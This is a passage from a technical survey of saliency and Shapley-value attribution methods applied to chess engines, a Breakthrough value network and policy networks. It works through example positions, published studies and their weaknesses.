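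Someone who knows the sequence can build it into the method. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes bringing causal knowledge into the attribution, and Kumar and colleagues explain that this means averaging only over certain orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. In the running position, one could add the pieces in the order in which the sequence uses them. The queen moves first and gets 0.20. If the bishop comes next, it gets 0.05 and the rook gets 0.25. But the bishop never moves, so one could just as well place it last, in which case the rook gets 0.10 and the bishop gets 0.20. In either order, the last piece gets the whole 0.15 for completing the trio.

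Both results are efficient. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that any weighting of the orders preserves the sum, and so does any way of dividing each interaction among its members, provided the shares are non-negative and add up to one. A rule could give the entire 0.15 to the rook because it delivers the mate, but that rule would need the principal variation as an input, as *PVCFA* does.

### Boards that never occur in a game

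Many of the boards used to compute a Shapley value look nothing like positions from real games. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this general problem with a model that has three features, the third of which always equals the product of the first two. To find out what the first two contribute, the usual methods combine them with values of the third that break this rule. The model has never seen such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs, so that the explanations looked fair.

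A value head has the same weakness. Suppose it overrates the board that keeps only the queen of the three pieces, scoring it 0.90 instead of 0.70. The other seven scores, including those for the actual position and for each single removal, stay the same. The queen's Shapley value rises from 0.25 to about 0.32, the rook's falls to about 0.12 and the bishop's to about 0.07. The map changes only because of a mistake on a board that would never arise from this position.

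One response is to leave such boards out. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of features are unacceptable for an explanation, and that Shapley values mislead partly because they count these sets. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) distinguishes off-manifold ways of scoring a coalition from on-manifold ones, which keep to inputs that resemble the data. Kumar and colleagues object that on-manifold scoring requires an additional model of how the features depend on each other, which the original model need not contain. In chess, that additional model would have to capture which pieces plausibly stand together, and its errors would also affect the map.

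The problem is smaller for a searching engine, because it can play out even a strange board under the rules of chess. But even if the engine scored all eight boards perfectly, most of the queen's credit would still come from positions without a combination. A researcher could instead admit only boards that differ from the real one by a single piece, which leaves the removal scores, and these add up to 0.80.

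### What it means for a piece to be absent

The Shapley formula is unique only once v is fixed, and v depends on what happens to the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi list several approaches, some of which replace a missing feature with its value in a baseline, while others average the model's output over the values the feature might have had. They call the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification for the method because these approaches lead to very different results.

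In the example with two guards, changing how missing pieces are treated changes the Shapley values, even though the position and the formula stay the same. When missing pieces were removed from the board, the rook got 2/3 and each guard got 1/6. If a missing piece instead counts as unknown, with an even chance of being on the board, v is the average score over the possibilities. Three of the eight possible combinations of pieces give White the mate, so v(∅) is 3/8 and the pieces share the remaining 5/8. The rook's Shapley value is then 11/24, or about 0.46, and each guard's is 1/12, or about 0.08.

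Averaging could even give credit to an empty square. Let v(S) be the average score of all positions in a large database that agree with the current one on the squares in S. Learning that h5 is empty may change this average, which would give the square a non-zero value, but that value would be hard to interpret. Once S includes a few squares, the database may hold no other position that agrees with the current one on all of them, and adding the remaining squares then changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value is unique in the data, this approach gives all features equal credit, whatever the model does with them. In another of their examples, the output is y², but a variable x that the model ignores receives half the credit because x and y occur together.

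They propose Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from a fixed baseline. They prove that it is the only method with a set of properties that includes linearity, symmetry and zero credit for features the model ignores. Taking pieces off a board is a version of this method, and a fairly natural one in chess, since players understand what it means for a piece to be gone. Like integrated gradients, however, Baseline Shapley depends on the chosen baseline.

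Someone also has to decide what counts as one player. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of a feature can change the credit of all the others. Grouping has a similar effect in the queen sacrifice. If the queen and bishop count as a single player, only two players share the 0.15. The pair gets 0.325, and the rook's credit rises from 0.15 to 0.175 even though the position is the same. Chess players would rarely think of a queen and a bishop as one unit, but the choice is less obvious in Go because connected stones live or die together.

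Some papers on logic-based explanation criticise the usual definitions of v more sharply. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule that explains the output, and proves for Boolean functions that an irrelevant feature can receive a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead traces the problem to the function that scores the coalitions, rather than to Shapley values themselves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a replacement based on logical explanations and calls the results "corrected SHAP scores", after SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attributions.

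This flaw does not appear in the example with two guards when absent pieces are removed from the board. The rook can force mate with either the bishop or the knight, so all three pieces are relevant and get some credit. The earlier values of 2/3 for the rook and 1/6 each for the bishop and knight came from a function that gives 1 to every coalition with a guaranteed mate and 0 to the others. Single removal does worse by this standard because it gives zero to the bishop and knight, which are both relevant.

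Il Idrissi and colleagues also consider the choice of v the most important decision and write that "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". They illustrate this with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the two inputs are correlated, averaging over the missing one adds terms to the Shapley values that have no counterpart in the model. A newer definition of v removes these terms and gives the first input x₁ + x₁x₂/2. A better definition of absence still doesn't solve the problem of crediting the combination, because the Shapley formula then splits the product equally between the inputs.

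### Different positions with the same map

A Shapley map reduces the scores of 2^n coalitions to n numbers, so different positions can produce the same map. For example, an invented quiet position could have the same base score of 0.50 and full score of 1.00 as the queen sacrifice, with the queen, rook and bishop adding 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 whatever else is on the board. The two positions have the same Shapley values, although only the queen sacrifice is a combination.

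| Quantity | Queen sacrifice | Quiet position |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of queen, rook and bishop | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Losses when removed | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Interaction of all three | 0.15 | 0 |

Either the removal scores or the interaction is enough to distinguish the two positions, but the Shapley values alone are not, even with perfect scores for all eight boards.

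Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove more generally that for moderately rich model classes, including neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing when a user tries to infer the model's behaviour from it. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. In a simple example from Kumar and colleagues, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a standard normal distribution in the population. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but any change from 1 lowers it.

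The theorem assumes inputs with a continuous range or at least many possible values, so it doesn't apply directly to pieces that are either present or absent. It also describes only what can happen and doesn't show that every map is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. This is easy to do for the running position, where removing the bishop shows whether the score depends on it, and the interaction computed from all eight boards shows whether the three pieces form a combination.

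A value head's outputs are only the network's own estimates, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same limit for agents that learn by trial and error. Shapley values for an agent's value function explain the function's predictions, but they don't explain what the agent does or how well it plays. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the usual axioms still allow only one way to divide such a prediction among the features.

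## Saliency maps on chess puzzles: examples, expert labels and automated tests

Chess puzzles are a convenient test for attribution maps because each has one winning move, usually with a short combination behind it. The early reference study, *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). According to its project page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), the original aim was to understand the moves of AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. The researchers found that existing maps missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones. However, almost all of their chess experiments use Stockfish 10, so the maps explain search results, not the output of a value head.

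### Three ways to score a removed piece

The study compares SARFA with two older methods. All three use occlusion to turn a position s into an altered position s′, but they compare the engine's outputs for the two positions differently. Let V(s) be the value of the position, Q(s, a) the engine's estimate of the value after move a, and â the move it chooses.

Greydanus and colleagues (2018) developed their maps for Atari video games. Their value map scores a piece by

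½ (V(s) − V(s′))²,

and a companion map applies the same formula to the move probabilities. Iyer and colleagues (2018) look only at the value of the chosen move:

Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â).

In the position with the bishop trap on b6, both methods highlight White's uninvolved queen on d1, because removing it lowers V(s) and the value of every move. Neither formula can distinguish pieces that make this particular move good from pieces that make White's whole position good.

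SARFA first converts the values of the moves into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

The drop in this share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), shows how much the piece matters to the chosen move relative to the alternatives. If every move loses the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

A second quantity checks whether removing the piece also changes the order among the other moves. The method leaves out â, computes shares for the remaining moves before and after the removal, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), and the piece's score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

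S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. K is meant to reduce the score of pieces such as the black pawn on c6, whose removal mainly improves a different bishop move.

To illustrate the effect on the queen, suppose White has only three moves, with the bishop move worth 2 pawns and the other two worth 0. A knight on a4 guards the bishop on b6, so without the knight White loses both the bishop and the trap. V is the value of the best move.

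| Piece removed | Bishop move | Other two moves | Value difference (Greydanus) | Action-value difference (Iyer) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| White queen | −7 | −9 | 40.5 | 9 | 0 |
| White knight | −4 | −3 | 12.5 | 6 | 0.77 |

The two older maps rank the queen above the knight, and SARFA reverses the order.

The same subtraction can give a vital piece a low score when more than one move wins. Suppose one of three moves starts a winning combination worth 10 and the other two are worth 0. If removing a certain rook makes all three equal, the rook's SARFA score is 0.80. If a second move also wins and needs the same rook, the score drops to 0.18, although the win depends on the rook as much as before. Puzzles with a single winning move largely avoid this problem, so they are favourable test cases for the method.

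Two other features of the formula matter for forced sequences. A piece gets a positive score only if removing it makes the move less attractive relative to the alternatives, so the map does not highlight a defender that makes the combination harder. The shares also depend on the unit of Q. If a move leads two rivals by two pawns each, its share is 0.79 when Q is measured in pawns and practically 1 when it is measured in centipawns. A forced mate, which engines report as a huge number, gets a share of 1 in either unit. Removing any piece the mate depends on then causes a large drop, so the map can hardly show which of these pieces matter more.

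Like other methods that remove one piece at a time, SARFA has trouble with redundant pieces, and *Explain Your Move* suggests removing several pieces together in future work.

### Three combinations and where they land

The study illustrates SARFA with three tactical positions, including its running example. In each, the first move gives up material and the third move justifies the sacrifice.

| First move | Pieces the paper links to the map | Continuation | Landing square of the 3rd move |
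|---|---|---|---|
| White rook takes on d6 | White's bishop and the pawn on e4 | Black's rook recaptures, the bishop pins it to the king, and the pawn can attack it | e5 |
| White queen takes on h7 | White's queen, rook and bishop | Black's king recaptures and the rook gives mate | h5 |
| Black rook takes on d4 | Black's queen and light-squared bishop, White's queen on d2 and rook on a5 | White's c-pawn recaptures and Black's other bishop attacks queen and rook together | b4 |

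In the first position, the paper names the pawn on e4 as the extra attacker. That pawn can attack a rook on d6 only by advancing to e5, so the combination continues there. Because e5 is empty, the saliency map can credit the advance only to the pawn's current square, just as it can credit the mate on h5 only to the rook's current square. The same applies to b4 if it is empty.

In the third position, the map also highlights pieces that never move in the main line. Black's queen and light-squared bishop threaten mate on g2, so White's queen has to guard that square while also protecting the rook on a5. When Black's other bishop attacks both the queen and the rook, the queen can no longer do both. Black never carries out the threat on g2, but the rook sacrifice would fail without it. The paper's explanation is convincing, but much of it comes from the text. The coloured pieces alone do not show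 which of them moves next, or that b4 is the key square.

The researchers chose the three positions themselves. Readers may also read too much into such examples, because anyone who already knows the combination will tend to find it in the map. Pálsson and Björnsson describe explanations based on input features as known to be unreliable and prone to confirmation bias in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*.

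An appendix to *Explain Your Move* offers a better check by showing three SARFA maps of the same position, one for each of Stockfish's three best moves. A pawn on g7 is highlighted for the queen move to d4, which protects it, but not for the other two moves. A piece's saliency therefore depends on the move being explained, and none of the maps divides the position's single score among the pieces.

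### What players and experts could confirm

To test whether the maps help people, the researchers gave forty players fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. The players were rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. For each puzzle, a player saw either the plain position or the position with one of the three maps.

| Shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
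|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus map | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer map | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA raised players' success rate by almost 16 percentage points compared with no map, and players were also faster. Both older maps lowered the success rate. The researchers observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

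The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map because they highlight only a few pieces, but in the table they have the lowest success rate and the longest time. Swapping the results of the two older methods would not resolve this contradiction, since both success rates are below the 56.67% recorded without a map. According to the paper's introduction, SARFA also improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, its success rate is 32 and 48 percentage points above those of the two older maps, and its time is 6% and 34% shorter. At least one of these accounts must contain a mistake, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

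The paper gives no error margins either. If the 600 attempts were spread evenly, each condition had about 150, but all the attempts come from the same forty players and fifteen puzzles. A few puzzles that suited one kind of map could shift the result noticeably.

The SARFA map hints at the solution because the researchers computed it for the winning move, which Stockfish had already found. That hint would explain even a reliable improvement. A player who sees a queen, a rook and a bishop highlighted has far fewer moves to consider and can work out the mate on h5 without further help. The study therefore supports the claim that SARFA picks out useful pieces, but it does not show that players could read the rest of the combination from the map.

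The second test uses expert labels, so it can be run without players. The researchers collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. They counted a piece as important if at least two experts marked it. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the important pieces from the others, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

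SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92 and outperformed the two older methods. It also outperformed versions that used only Δp or only K, or that combined them by a plain average, a geometric mean or the minimum. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed one random piece that the experts had considered unimportant from each puzzle and recomputed the maps. It was also 0.92 when they did the same with a piece that SARFA had rated unimportant.

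The paper describes each method's output as a list of squares with scores but does not specify whether empty squares count as unimportant items, which affects how impressive 0.92 is. Take a puzzle with 20 pieces, 5 of them important, and 44 empty squares that all score zero. If the empty squares count, a method that gave the pieces random positive scores would reach about 0.87. If only pieces count, the same method would get 0.5, and 0.92 would be a strong result.

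In either case, the test cannot detect when a map fails to highlight an important empty square. The experts marked only pieces, so in the queen sacrifice they could choose the rook but not h5. A map that correctly coloured h5 would earn no points for it, and would lose points if empty squares count as unimportant. The test could have covered the squares used in future moves if the experts had marked squares as well as pieces, or if the researchers had taken the landing squares from Stockfish's principal variation.

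The dataset also contains no quiet positions, so it cannot show whether SARFA's maps differ when there is a combination on the board. Others have since adapted perturbation maps more closely to chess, for instance in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021).

### A value network for a simpler game

The most thorough automated comparison on a network's value output, *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, uses the game Breakthrough instead of chess. In Breakthrough, every piece moves one row forward, straight or diagonally, and the first player to reach the far side wins. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), includes that study and gives fuller results.

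The network has the same general design as AlphaZero but is much smaller. It learned from 630,000 games against itself on a board with six rows and five columns. Its input is only the current board, so attributions cannot credit earlier positions. The study compares seven methods for explaining the network's value estimate, a number between −1 and 1. Previous sections covered four of them: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. GradientShap averages gradients at random points between the position and one or more reference inputs. DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference backwards through the layers. LIME removes random sets of pieces, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.

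Pálsson argues that we can expect such maps to reflect coming moves, because a value estimate predicts the result if both sides continue to play as the agent would. Explaining the estimate therefore also explains, to some extent, what is about to happen, and one can compare the map with the principal variation. This argument is sensible for a network that has learned to anticipate the result, but it does not mean that the map will show the moves themselves, since the map can only credit the network's inputs.

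In one position from the study, White is to move and has a winning attack that needs only the pieces on d4 and c3. Occlusion highlights these two pieces, a white piece on a4 and four black defenders. Sampled Shapley values and LIME give mostly similar results but assign much more importance to a black piece on b4. If that piece were removed, White would have additional ways to win by moving a piece to b4 immediately.

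This is the closest any map in the study comes to crediting the square of a coming move, and it happens only because a black piece stands on b4. Occlusion probably misses the piece because White is already winning through d4 and c3, so removing it to open another winning route barely changes the score. LIME and the Shapley method also use boards where the main attack is missing, and on those boards the defender on b4 affects the score more. The methods differ for the same reason in the earlier example of two pieces guarding g6.

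The study's first quantitative test used 10,000 positions from the agent's own games, each stopped at a random point between the 10th and the 30th move. The agent played each position out against itself once unchanged, once without the piece that a method ranked highest for the player to move, and once without the lowest-ranked piece. The results are split into nine groups by the network's original estimate. The table shows the share of games won by the player to move in two of these groups, with average estimates of 0 and 0.90.

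| Method | Even positions, highest-ranked piece removed | Even positions, lowest-ranked piece removed | Winning positions, highest-ranked piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
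| GradientShap | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

In winning positions, losing the top-ranked piece usually reduced the win rate from 0.90 to between 0.50 and 0.57. Gradient times input did clearly worse. In even positions, its top-ranked piece was hardly more important than its lowest-ranked one.

Occlusion's good result is expected, because it chooses the piece whose removal changes the network's estimate most, and the test then removes one piece. The researchers also tested removing several pieces. They started from positions where the player to move was a slight favourite, removed the lowest-ranked pieces one after another, and recorded how long the advantage lasted. It lasted longest with LIME and sampled Shapley values, while occlusion and gradient times input did worst. Occlusion gives low ranks to interchangeable pieces, such as the two guards of g6, so this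 test may remove both.

A third test, the most relevant to forced sequences, took positions four moves before the end of a game and measured how much importance each method gave to the piece that would win by reaching the far side. LIME and sampled Shapley values tended to single out this piece, rating it much higher than the other methods did. Occlusion rated it lowest.

This could mean that the network had anticipated the breakthrough or, more simply, that it rated the piece highly for being well advanced. Advanced pieces are generally valuable in Breakthrough, and a piece that wins four moves later can be at most three rows from its goal. The researchers trained a second model to predict a piece's importance from features such as its row, its support from other pieces and the number of captures available to it. The row was the best predictor for all three methods they examined. It had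 about five times the influence of the next feature for sampled Shapley values, but only about twice the influence for occlusion.

This pattern matches the results of the third test, in which sampled Shapley values did well and occlusion did badly. However, the row can't fully explain those results. Integrated gradients depended on it even more strongly, about six times as much as on the next feature, yet singled out the winning piece less well. Comparing the winning piece with equally advanced pieces that did not win would help to separate the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

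It also did not separate positions with a forced win from quiet ones. The nine groups reflect the network's evaluation of the position, and a high evaluation can come from either a forced breakthrough or a lasting advantage. No automated test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the two kinds of position when testing gradient or occlusion maps of a game network.

### Hiding pieces from a policy network

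Hammersborg and Strümke show puzzles and ordinary positions separately, but give no scores for either. Their map comes from the masking network described earlier, which gives each of the 768 entries in the piece grids a probability of staying visible. During training, a penalty on the sum of these probabilities keeps them low, while the chess network must still predict good moves. Pieces that the masking network usually leaves visible appear bright on the map.

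Unlike gradient maps, this method guarantees that the chess network cannot use a hidden entry, because the network never receives it. But the guarantee applies to a new network, which was trained to imitate the move probabilities of a finished Leela-type network while the masker hid parts of its input. The researchers trained this copy because training a strong chess network and a masker together from the beginning would take too much compute. The map therefore explains how the copy chooses moves with limited information, and it does not cover the value head.

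On puzzles from Lichess, the researchers found that most maps captured the essence of the solution, with two exceptions. In one, a puzzle with mate on the first move, the black king was rather dark although it was the target. The researchers suspected that the copy could guess where the king was, since a king and rook are often arranged that way in that corner after castling. When they moved the king to a less usual square, it became much brighter.

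The map depends both on how hard a piece is to guess from the rest of the board and on its role in the combination. In the queen sacrifice on h7, Black's king could be dark for the same reason if it stands where a castled king usually does.

In the second exception, the masker hid the bishop that had to make the winning move. Nothing else in the copy's input showed that the bishop was there, and the copy seems to have missed the solution. The map accurately reflected the copy's input, but it would have misled a person using it to learn about the combination.

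For comparison, the researchers made saliency maps of nine positions from three famous games, including Garry Kasparov's first game against the IBM computer Deep Blue. They judged that the maps captured most immediate threats and correctly left seemingly irrelevant pieces dark. This judgment rests only on their own reading of the maps. They also warn that the masker may teach the copy unnatural ways of encoding a position, so that a missing piece is disguised rather than unused.

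### Integrated gradients and a pair of pawn sacrifices

In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) applied integrated gradients to the value output of a chess network. They mainly wanted to test whether extra input grids improve play. Their new input had 52 grids instead of the standard 39, including grids for the material balance, the pieces giving check and all the pieces of each side. Together, the new input and a new form of value output made their version of AlphaZero about 180 Elo points stronger.

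Most of their attributions are averages for whole grids, with the average position in their validation data as the baseline. By this measure, for example, the piece grids matter a great deal and the record of recent moves matters little. Such averages cannot explain an individual combination. The researchers point out that the king grid's low average may be misleading. A king is always on the board, and its position can help or hurt, so its positive and negative credits may cancel out.

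They also made maps of two endgames, one of which contains a forced win. In that endgame, from a 1955 game between Alexander Kotov and Mikhail Botvinnik, Black is to move and gives up the pawns on g6 and d5 by pushing them to g5 and d4. This creates a new passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop. Because g5 and d4 are empty in the position the network evaluates, they are future-move squares in the same sense as h5.

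For this map, Czech and colleagues used an input of all zeros as the baseline, so the piece grids contribute no attribution to g5 or d4. But the map combines all the grids, and the new input includes a checkerboard pattern. Any colour on g5 or d4 must come from additional grids like this one or from the record of recent moves, not from the coming pawn moves.

The scores also raise doubt about whether either network identified the win. On a scale from −1 to 1, from the point of view of the player to move, the standard network gives Black 0.41 and the improved one 0.42. A network that had identified the win should give a score close to 1. The researchers also tested 15 drawn endgames of the same type, in which each side has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of different colours. Ignoring the sign, the average score for these draws was 0.45 for the standard network and 0.40 for the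 improved one. Neither network scores the won endgame very differently from a draw.

Black is also a pawn ahead in the Kotov position, which could explain a moderate advantage without any sacrifice. The map may therefore accurately explain the score and still show nothing about the combination.

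## Shapley values computed on real chess positions

Unlike the gradient map of the Kotov position, which explained a network that had probably missed the combination, published Shapley values for individual chess pieces explain the score of an engine that searches and usually finds such combinations. The main source is Spinnato, who works through nine boards, including puzzles, endgames and positions from master games.

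### From an engine score to piece values

Spinnato first converts Stockfish's centipawn score into a winning probability for White, using the logistic curve given earlier. Every altered position keeps both kings, the side to move and the castling rights. All other pieces are players in the Shapley calculation. The board with only the kings has a winning probability of 0.5, so the pieces' Shapley values add up to the full position's winning probability minus 0.5. A positive value favours White.

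In his simplest example, two white rooks face a black queen and the score is level. Each rook gets +0.28 and the queen −0.56. He prints the scores for all eight combinations of these pieces, and the Shapley formula gives the same values when applied to them. Without the queen, one rook brings White to about 0.98, which is so near the top of the scale that the second rook adds less than 0.02.

Many altered boards are illegal, because a king may not be in check when it is the opponent's turn. In that case the protocol gives the turn to the other side. If the board is still illegal, for example because both kings are in check, it gets a default score of 0.5, the same as a draw.

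Stockfish 17.1 searches each altered board for at most 0.1 seconds, compared with five seconds for the original, and the SHAP software evaluates at most 10,000 altered boards. Thirteen non-king pieces produce 8,192 boards, which is below that limit, and fourteen produce 16,384, which exceeds it. Spinnato gives about 14 pieces as the practical limit, with about five minutes of computing time. 10,000 searches of 0.1 seconds each would take almost 17 minutes if run one after another, so many must have ended early, run in parallel or reused earlier results.

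### Lost turns and short searches

These settings can distort the values for a forced sequence in two ways. Both are inferences from the protocol, and Spinnato's paper tests neither.

A combination usually works only if the side playing it is to move. Suppose White has a winning queen sacrifice, and a black pawn far from the sacrifice shields Black's king from a white bishop. Removing the pawn puts the king in check on White's turn, so the protocol gives the turn to Black. Black answers the check with a king move that also avoids the sacrifice. White's score drops, so the black pawn appears to have been helping White. In other positions the change of turn does no harm, because it is as if White had just given the check.

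*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often illegal boards occur. It removes single pieces from more than 500,000 positions in grandmaster games and computes over 12 million piece values with Stockfish 17, skipping illegal boards instead of repairing them. In one example, only a black rook on g6 shields the king on h7 from a white piece on e4, so the rook has no recorded value. About 1% of the values are missing, some of them because of irregular engine behaviour. The share of illegal boards is probably higher in a Shapley calculation, which removes several pieces at once and so opens more lines to the kings.

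The shorter search causes a different error. Suppose the five-second search finds a deep win that raises White's score from 0.55 to 0.97, and the 0.1-second search misses it on every altered board. The extra 0.42 then appears only when all the pieces are present. The Shapley formula divides it equally among them, so with 14 pieces each gets 0.03, including black pieces and pawns that have nothing to do with the win.

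### A pawn that blocks its own rook

In one of Spinnato's positions, White is to move but Black is winning. The score is 0.031, equivalent to a lead of about nine pawns for Black. White's pawn on f4 has a Shapley value of −0.16, so on average its presence helps Black.

Without the pawn, White's rook on f3 attacks the black king on f7. The white queen on a8 covers e8, f8 and g8, the rook covers f6, and black pawns occupy the remaining squares around the king. Black can neither block the check nor capture the rook, so it is checkmate. But the board is illegal because Black is in check on White's turn, and it counts as a mate only after the protocol gives the turn to Black. The protocol has to change the turn on every board that keeps the rook and lacks the pawn, which is a quarter of the 512 possible boards. Tang and colleagues' rule would leave the pawn without a value.

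The map correctly marks the pawn as an obstacle, which a beginner might miss, but it doesn't show that White can't remove the pawn quickly. The pawn can leave the f-file only by capturing on e6 or g6, and it must first advance to f5, which gives Black a turn in between. The score of 0.031 suggests that this is too slow. The pawn's value thus comes partly from a mate that White cannot reach in the game, and the map doesn't show how Black wins.

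### The double pin

The next position contains a forced win. White has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3. Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7. The bishop pins the black queen to its king along the diagonal, and the black queen pins the white queen to its king along the seventh rank.

White moves the king to h8, where no black piece can check it, and this frees the white queen. In the printed line, Black's queen takes the bishop and the white queen mates on c8. Black's other legal replies all allow mate on the third move too.

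With only four players, one can check the map by hand. White wins every board with both white pieces, and the board with only the white queen. Black wins every board with black pieces and no white ones, and those with both black pieces and one white piece. The rest are draws. Scoring wins as 1, draws as 0.5 and losses as 0 gives almost exactly the published values.

| Piece | Spinnato's value | Value from wins, draws and losses |
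|---|---|---|
| White queen | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| White bishop | +0.41 | +0.42 |
| Black rook | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Black queen | −0.23 | −0.25 |

Four of the 16 boards are illegal because they have the bishop but not the black queen. Changing whose turn it is makes three of them legal and doesn't change who wins. The fourth has only the bishop and the black rook besides the kings. Both kings are in check, so the protocol uses its default of 0.5.

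Spinnato suggests that the black queen's low value could help a novice notice that it is pinned. This is doubtful, because the queen and rook have equal values in the simpler calculation, and the published gap is only 0.04. A queen and a rook can easily get similar values on this scale, since either can beat a bare king. The bishop's value is better evidence, because a lone bishop can't win, so its value must come from what it does against the black pieces. The actual position, where removing the bishop turns White's win into a loss, contributes 0.25 of the bishop's 0.42.

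The map doesn't show the solution's first move, a king move, because the king isn't a player in the Shapley calculation. The mating square, c8, gets no credit because it is empty. The map also doesn't show that Black will capture the highly valued bishop on the second move.

### The knight that seems to do nothing

In a puzzle with mate on the third move, White has a queen on e1, a rook on c7, a pawn on b7, a knight on a7 and a king on e8. Black has only a king on b8 and a rook on a8. The queen gets +0.31, the white rook +0.24, the pawn +0.07 and the knight +0.02, while Black's rook gets −0.14. Spinnato concludes that the knight hardly contributes and is probably not the piece to move.

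The second part of this is good advice because the solution begins with the queen moving to b4. Black then has three legal replies, and the paper prints only the first.

| Black's reply | Mating move | Role of the knight | Role of the pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes knight | Rook to c8 | Gone | Guards a8 and c8 |
| King takes knight | Pawn to b8, becoming a knight | Gone | Gives mate |
| King takes rook | Pawn takes a8, becoming a knight | Guards c6 and c8 | Gives mate |

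The knight on a7 is needed in the third line because without it the king would escape to c6 or c8. The pawn is needed in all three lines, but its Shapley value is only 0.07.

Much of this happens because a quick mate and any other easy win have nearly the same winning probability. Without the knight, White can still take the rook on a8 with the pawn and promote to a queen, so the winning probability stays close to 1. The Shapley values therefore help show which pieces White needs to win the game, but someone using them to understand the mate in the puzzle could dismiss the knight too early.

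### Longer lines and a king move

Two of Spinnato's endgames depend on longer plans. In one, a white bishop goes to b6, d4, g7 and c3 in turn, attacking pawns on opposite sides of the board until Black's knight can no longer defend them and Black loses the pawn on a5. The line is seven moves long, counting both sides. The bishop gets the largest value, +0.36, and the knight gets −0.26, which fits the plan. But the two pawns under attack, on a5 and h6, have two of the three smallest values on the board. All four squares the bishop visits are empty at the start, so the map does not show its route.

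In the other endgame, Black pushes a pawn from f5 to f4, where either of two white pawns can take it. Spinnato calls this the critical move, but the Shapley values don't indicate that the f-pawn should move. The f5 pawn gets −0.22, slightly smaller in magnitude than the values for the black pawns on e4 (−0.24) and g4 (−0.25).

He presents a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov as a failure of the method. The best move is White's king from f1 to g1, but the king can't get any credit because the method never removes it from the board. The map highlights other features, such as Black's passed pawn on d3, whose absence lets White mate on several altered boards. White's rook on d1 gets +0.30, White's largest value after the queen's, although the king move lets Black's queen take the rook with check. As with the queen sacrifice on h7, the piece gets a high value, but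 the map doesn't show that White is offering it.

Stockfish scores this position at 0.543, roughly half a pawn in White's favour. The search therefore hadn't found a forced win, and the map explains a nearly level score. The position has 14 non-king pieces, which form 16,384 possible coalitions, so the 10,000 boards can't cover them all.

### What a searched score adds

A searched score includes whatever the engine found in the coming moves. In the double pin, Stockfish's search reaches the mate on c8 and scores the position as a win, and the Shapley calculation divides that score among the pieces now on the board. The resulting values match those computed from simple wins, draws and losses, so they depend little on Stockfish's inner workings. Any engine that evaluated the 16 boards correctly would produce nearly the same map. The values reflect both the game and the engine's evaluation of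 it, but they don't show how a neural network calculates or whether it detected the mate in a single pass.

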